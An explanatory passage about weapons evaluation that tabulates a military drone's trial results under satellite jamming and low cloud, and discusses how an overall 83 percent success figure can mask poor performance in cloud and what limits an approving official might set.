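| Claim | A soldier with two weeks' training can send the drone to a truck 8 km away, and it will circle within 50 metres |
| Version | Six production aircraft, software 2.3, no changes during the counted flights |
| No jamming, clear day | 20 successes in 20 flights; compatible success rates 86 to 100% |
| Satellite jamming, clear day | 17 in 20; 62 to 97% |
| Satellite jamming, low cloud | 3 in 8; 9 to 76% |
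| Failures | Eight: six lost their position, one battery ran out, one unexplained; logs attached |
| Excluded flights | Two, because the jammer was off; both reached the truck |
| Company assistance | Radio advice on four other flights, reported separately; none on the counted flights |
| Independence | Army evaluators ran the trial and chose the routes; the company did not see them beforehand |
| Not tested | Night, temperatures below 0 °C, spoofing, command-link jamming |
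| New trial needed after | Any change to the navigation software or camera, a new automatic response to link loss, or a new type of enemy jammer |

The drone succeeded on 40 of 48 counted flights, or 83 percent. A seller could truthfully quote this figure without revealing that the drone failed on most of its flights under jamming in low cloud. The two excluded flights were both successes, so leaving them out didn't raise the success rate. If they had been failures, a reader would want to examine the reason for excluding them.

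The official could approve the drone for clear days, forbid its use in low cloud, and order more flights at night and with the command link jammed. The directive requires commanders to use such weapons in a manner consistent with their testing, so these limits should apply in the field as well. Soldiers will sometimes need the drone on a cloudy day anyway, and the crew's commander should then at least know that it reached the truck on only three of eight flights in those conditions.
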